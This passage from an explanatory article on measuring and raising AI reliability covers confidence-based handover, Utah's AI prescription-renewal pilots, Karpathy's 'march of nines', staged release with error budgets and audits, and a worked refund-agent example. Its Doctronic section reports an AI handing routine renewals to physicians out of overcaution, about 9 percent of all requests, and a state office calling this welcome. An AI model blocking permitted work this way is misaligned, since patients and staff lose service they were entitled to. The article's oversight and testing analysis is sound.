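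|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 90% | 1 in 450 |
| 3,000 | 97 | 70% | 1 in 2,333 |
| 5,000 | 99 | 50% | 1 in 5,000 |

This system's confidence ratings are very informative, but it does not reach 99.99 percent reliability even when it hands over half of its tasks. If the ratings were uninformative, handing over half would leave the failure rate on the rest at 1 in 100.

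An AI system in Utah shows this trade in practice. The company Doctronic has used it since January 2026 to handle prescription renewal requests, under an agreement that exempts the company from some state rules. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the rest. They judged 31 percent of the handovers overcautious.

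These figures imply that about 26 percent of all requests needed a physician's attention, and that the AI handed over about three quarters of those. It also handed over about 9 percent of all requests unnecessarily. The state's AI office called this overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. A lower threshold for handing over requests would probably catch more of those the AI missed, but it would also send more routine renewals to physicians.

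### Does each nine take the same amount of work?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, calls progress in reliability a "march of nines". In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time reaches only the first nine, and that each further nine takes the same amount of work.

The idea comes from self-driving. Karpathy had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014, yet more than a decade later he considered the technology far from finished. He estimates that his team added two or three nines of reliability in his five years at Tesla. He expects the same pattern in software that people depend on, because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data.

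Patel objected that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Bringing these models into a new field might then be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much the models provide without extra work, and said they still have many gaps.

For language models, whether the evidence supports Karpathy depends on what counts as work. If work means computing, Meyerson and colleagues' formula supports him. When each answer is 99 percent reliable, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote divides the failure rate by about 99, so adding two nines takes about the same amount of extra computing at every level. This stops being true once the remaining failures are shared across repeated attempts, as the Colombian law results suggest they often are.

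Each additional nine of reliability seems to take more work than the last, if work means finding and confirming improvements. Each time, a team needs about ten times as many random tasks, both to collect failures to study and to confirm the new failure rate.

Testing Karpathy's rule would require records of how much effort each nine took on one fixed kind of task. His estimate is too rough for that, and his example is about cars, so the rule is best treated as a warning against assuming the last nines will come quickly.

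### Releasing in stages

A company can limit the harm from a wrong estimate by releasing a system in stages. In shadow use, the system processes real requests while people still make the decisions, and the company compares the system's answers with theirs. This tests the system on the real mix of requests without putting customers at risk, but it can't show how customers would respond to the system's replies.

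Next, the company lets the system act on a small share of requests and increases the share if the results are good. Engineers call this a canary release. Murphy and Underwood explain that it works less well for AI models than for ordinary software. A model's results depend on user behavior, which changes over time, so collecting the evidence may take longer than the release schedule allows. Several models running at once can also influence each other, leaving no stable baseline for comparison.

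Before each stage, the company should set an error budget, which is the number of failures it will accept over a period. A service with a million tasks a day and a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 has a budget of 3,000 failures a month. If the company uses up the budget, it stops expanding and fixes the causes. It should also write a stop rule for sudden problems before release, so that nobody has to argue about it during an incident.

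Both depend on audits, in which people check a random sample of finished work. At a failure rate of 0.01 percent, auditing 1,000 tasks a day turns up about one failure every ten days. That is too few to reveal quickly that the rate has doubled, but enough to catch a large jump. Suppose the rule is to stop whenever a day's audit finds at least three failures.

| True failure rate | Failures found per day, on average | Chance of stopping on a given day |
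|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | about 1 in 6,500 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 8% |
| 1% | 10 | 99.7% |

After each update, the company should test the system again and return to an earlier stage. A company that rents a model may not know when to do this. Murphy and Underwood point out that a provider can change a model or its instructions without changing its name, so "GPT-4o" may not be the same system two hours later. Running a fixed set of test questions every day can reveal some of these changes.

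### Utah's published criteria

Utah has published numerical release criteria for a second company, Legion, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and the AI and physician must agree in more than 98 percent of cases. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the agreement rate must exceed 99 percent. After that, they check only a random sample each month. At every stage, the AI must hand over a case if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

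These tests are too small to establish very high reliability. The second test allows nine disagreements in 1,000, and a system with nine could still have a true disagreement rate of about 1.6 percent. A system with a true rate of exactly 1 percent would have about a 46 percent chance of passing. Physicians can also agree with a wrong decision. In Doctronic's pilot, they judged renewals on the information that the AI had gathered, so they could miss a problem it had not asked about.

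Doctronic's pilot has similar stages. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. Before the launch, the company told regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases. The pilot's 91 percent agreement on recommended renewals would have failed Legion's first test. The gap between the two figures may be partly because urgent care is different work from renewing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the pilot's results came from a small sample and from Doctronic's own physicians, and that the state has begun an independent review.

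The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also lets either side end the pilot at any time, and it requires monthly reports on agreement rates and complaints. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill. News From The States reports that the state may change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks, and that outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse.

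Progress has been slow. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites company data in which the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. Utah accepts less review for acne creams and gels, a lower-risk use. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a pilot in which physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions beforehand, the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10 percent each month.

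### A refund agent, from target to decision

A hypothetical online shop receives 2,000 refund requests a day on orders under 200 dollars and wants an AI agent to decide them. A clerk costs 4 dollars per request and the agent 50 cents, while a wrong decision that nobody catches costs 100 dollars on average. The agent would break even at about one failure in 30, or 67 wrong decisions a day. The shop's complaints team can handle only two a day, so the shop sets a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 decisions.

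The shop first tests the agent on 5,000 past requests and records 75 failures. Clerks read all of them and find that 15 were correct decisions that the shop's records had marked wrong. The other 60 failures give a pass rate of 98.8 percent. When the shop reruns those 60 requests, 35 fail nearly every time. All of these involve gift cards, so the shop sends gift-card orders to clerks. It then adds a second model from another developer and also sends clerks any request on which the two models disagree.

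| System | Requests decided without a clerk | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 5,000 | 60 | 1 in 83 |
| Clerks handle gift-card orders | 4,750 | 25 | 1 in 190 |
| Clerks also handle disagreements | 4,400 | 3 | 1 in 1,467 |

The last result looks good enough, but the shop chose both checks after seeing these failures, so it needs new data. It runs the system in shadow use for six days, which produces 10,560 decisions at 88 percent coverage. The shop decides in advance to accept no more than five failures. Clerks decide every request themselves, and a supervisor settles each difference and checks a sample of the cases where the clerk and the system agree. The supervisor finds four failures. The shop can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,150, so the system passes.

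For the next 30 days, the system handles a tenth of the requests, and clerks check all 5,280 of its decisions within a day. They find two failures, the number predicted from the shadow test. The shop then releases the system to all customers.

At full volume, the system makes about 52,800 decisions a month, which gives an error budget of 52 failures. Clerks audit 300 decisions a day, or about one in six, so nine failures in a month's audits would suggest that the budget has been used up. The shop will switch the system off if one day's audit finds three failures. At the failure rate from the shadow test, this would happen by chance about once in 12 years. If both checks stopped working and the failure rate returned to 1.2 percent, the audits would lead to a shutdown within two days about 91 percent of the time. Any new version of either model must pass another six days of shadow use.

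If each audit costs 2 dollars, the shop saves about 5,370 dollars a day after paying for the models, the remaining clerks, the audits and the expected failures.

The shop then considers letting the same system close customers' accounts on request. A wrongful closure permanently deletes the customer's purchase history, so the shop sets a limit of 1 wrongful closure in 10,000 decisions. Confirming that the system meets this limit would take about 30,000 decisions without a failure. If the system closed accounts wrongly as often as it got refunds wrong, its chance of passing this test would be about 1 in 85,000. The shop decides against the release and leaves account closures to its clerks.
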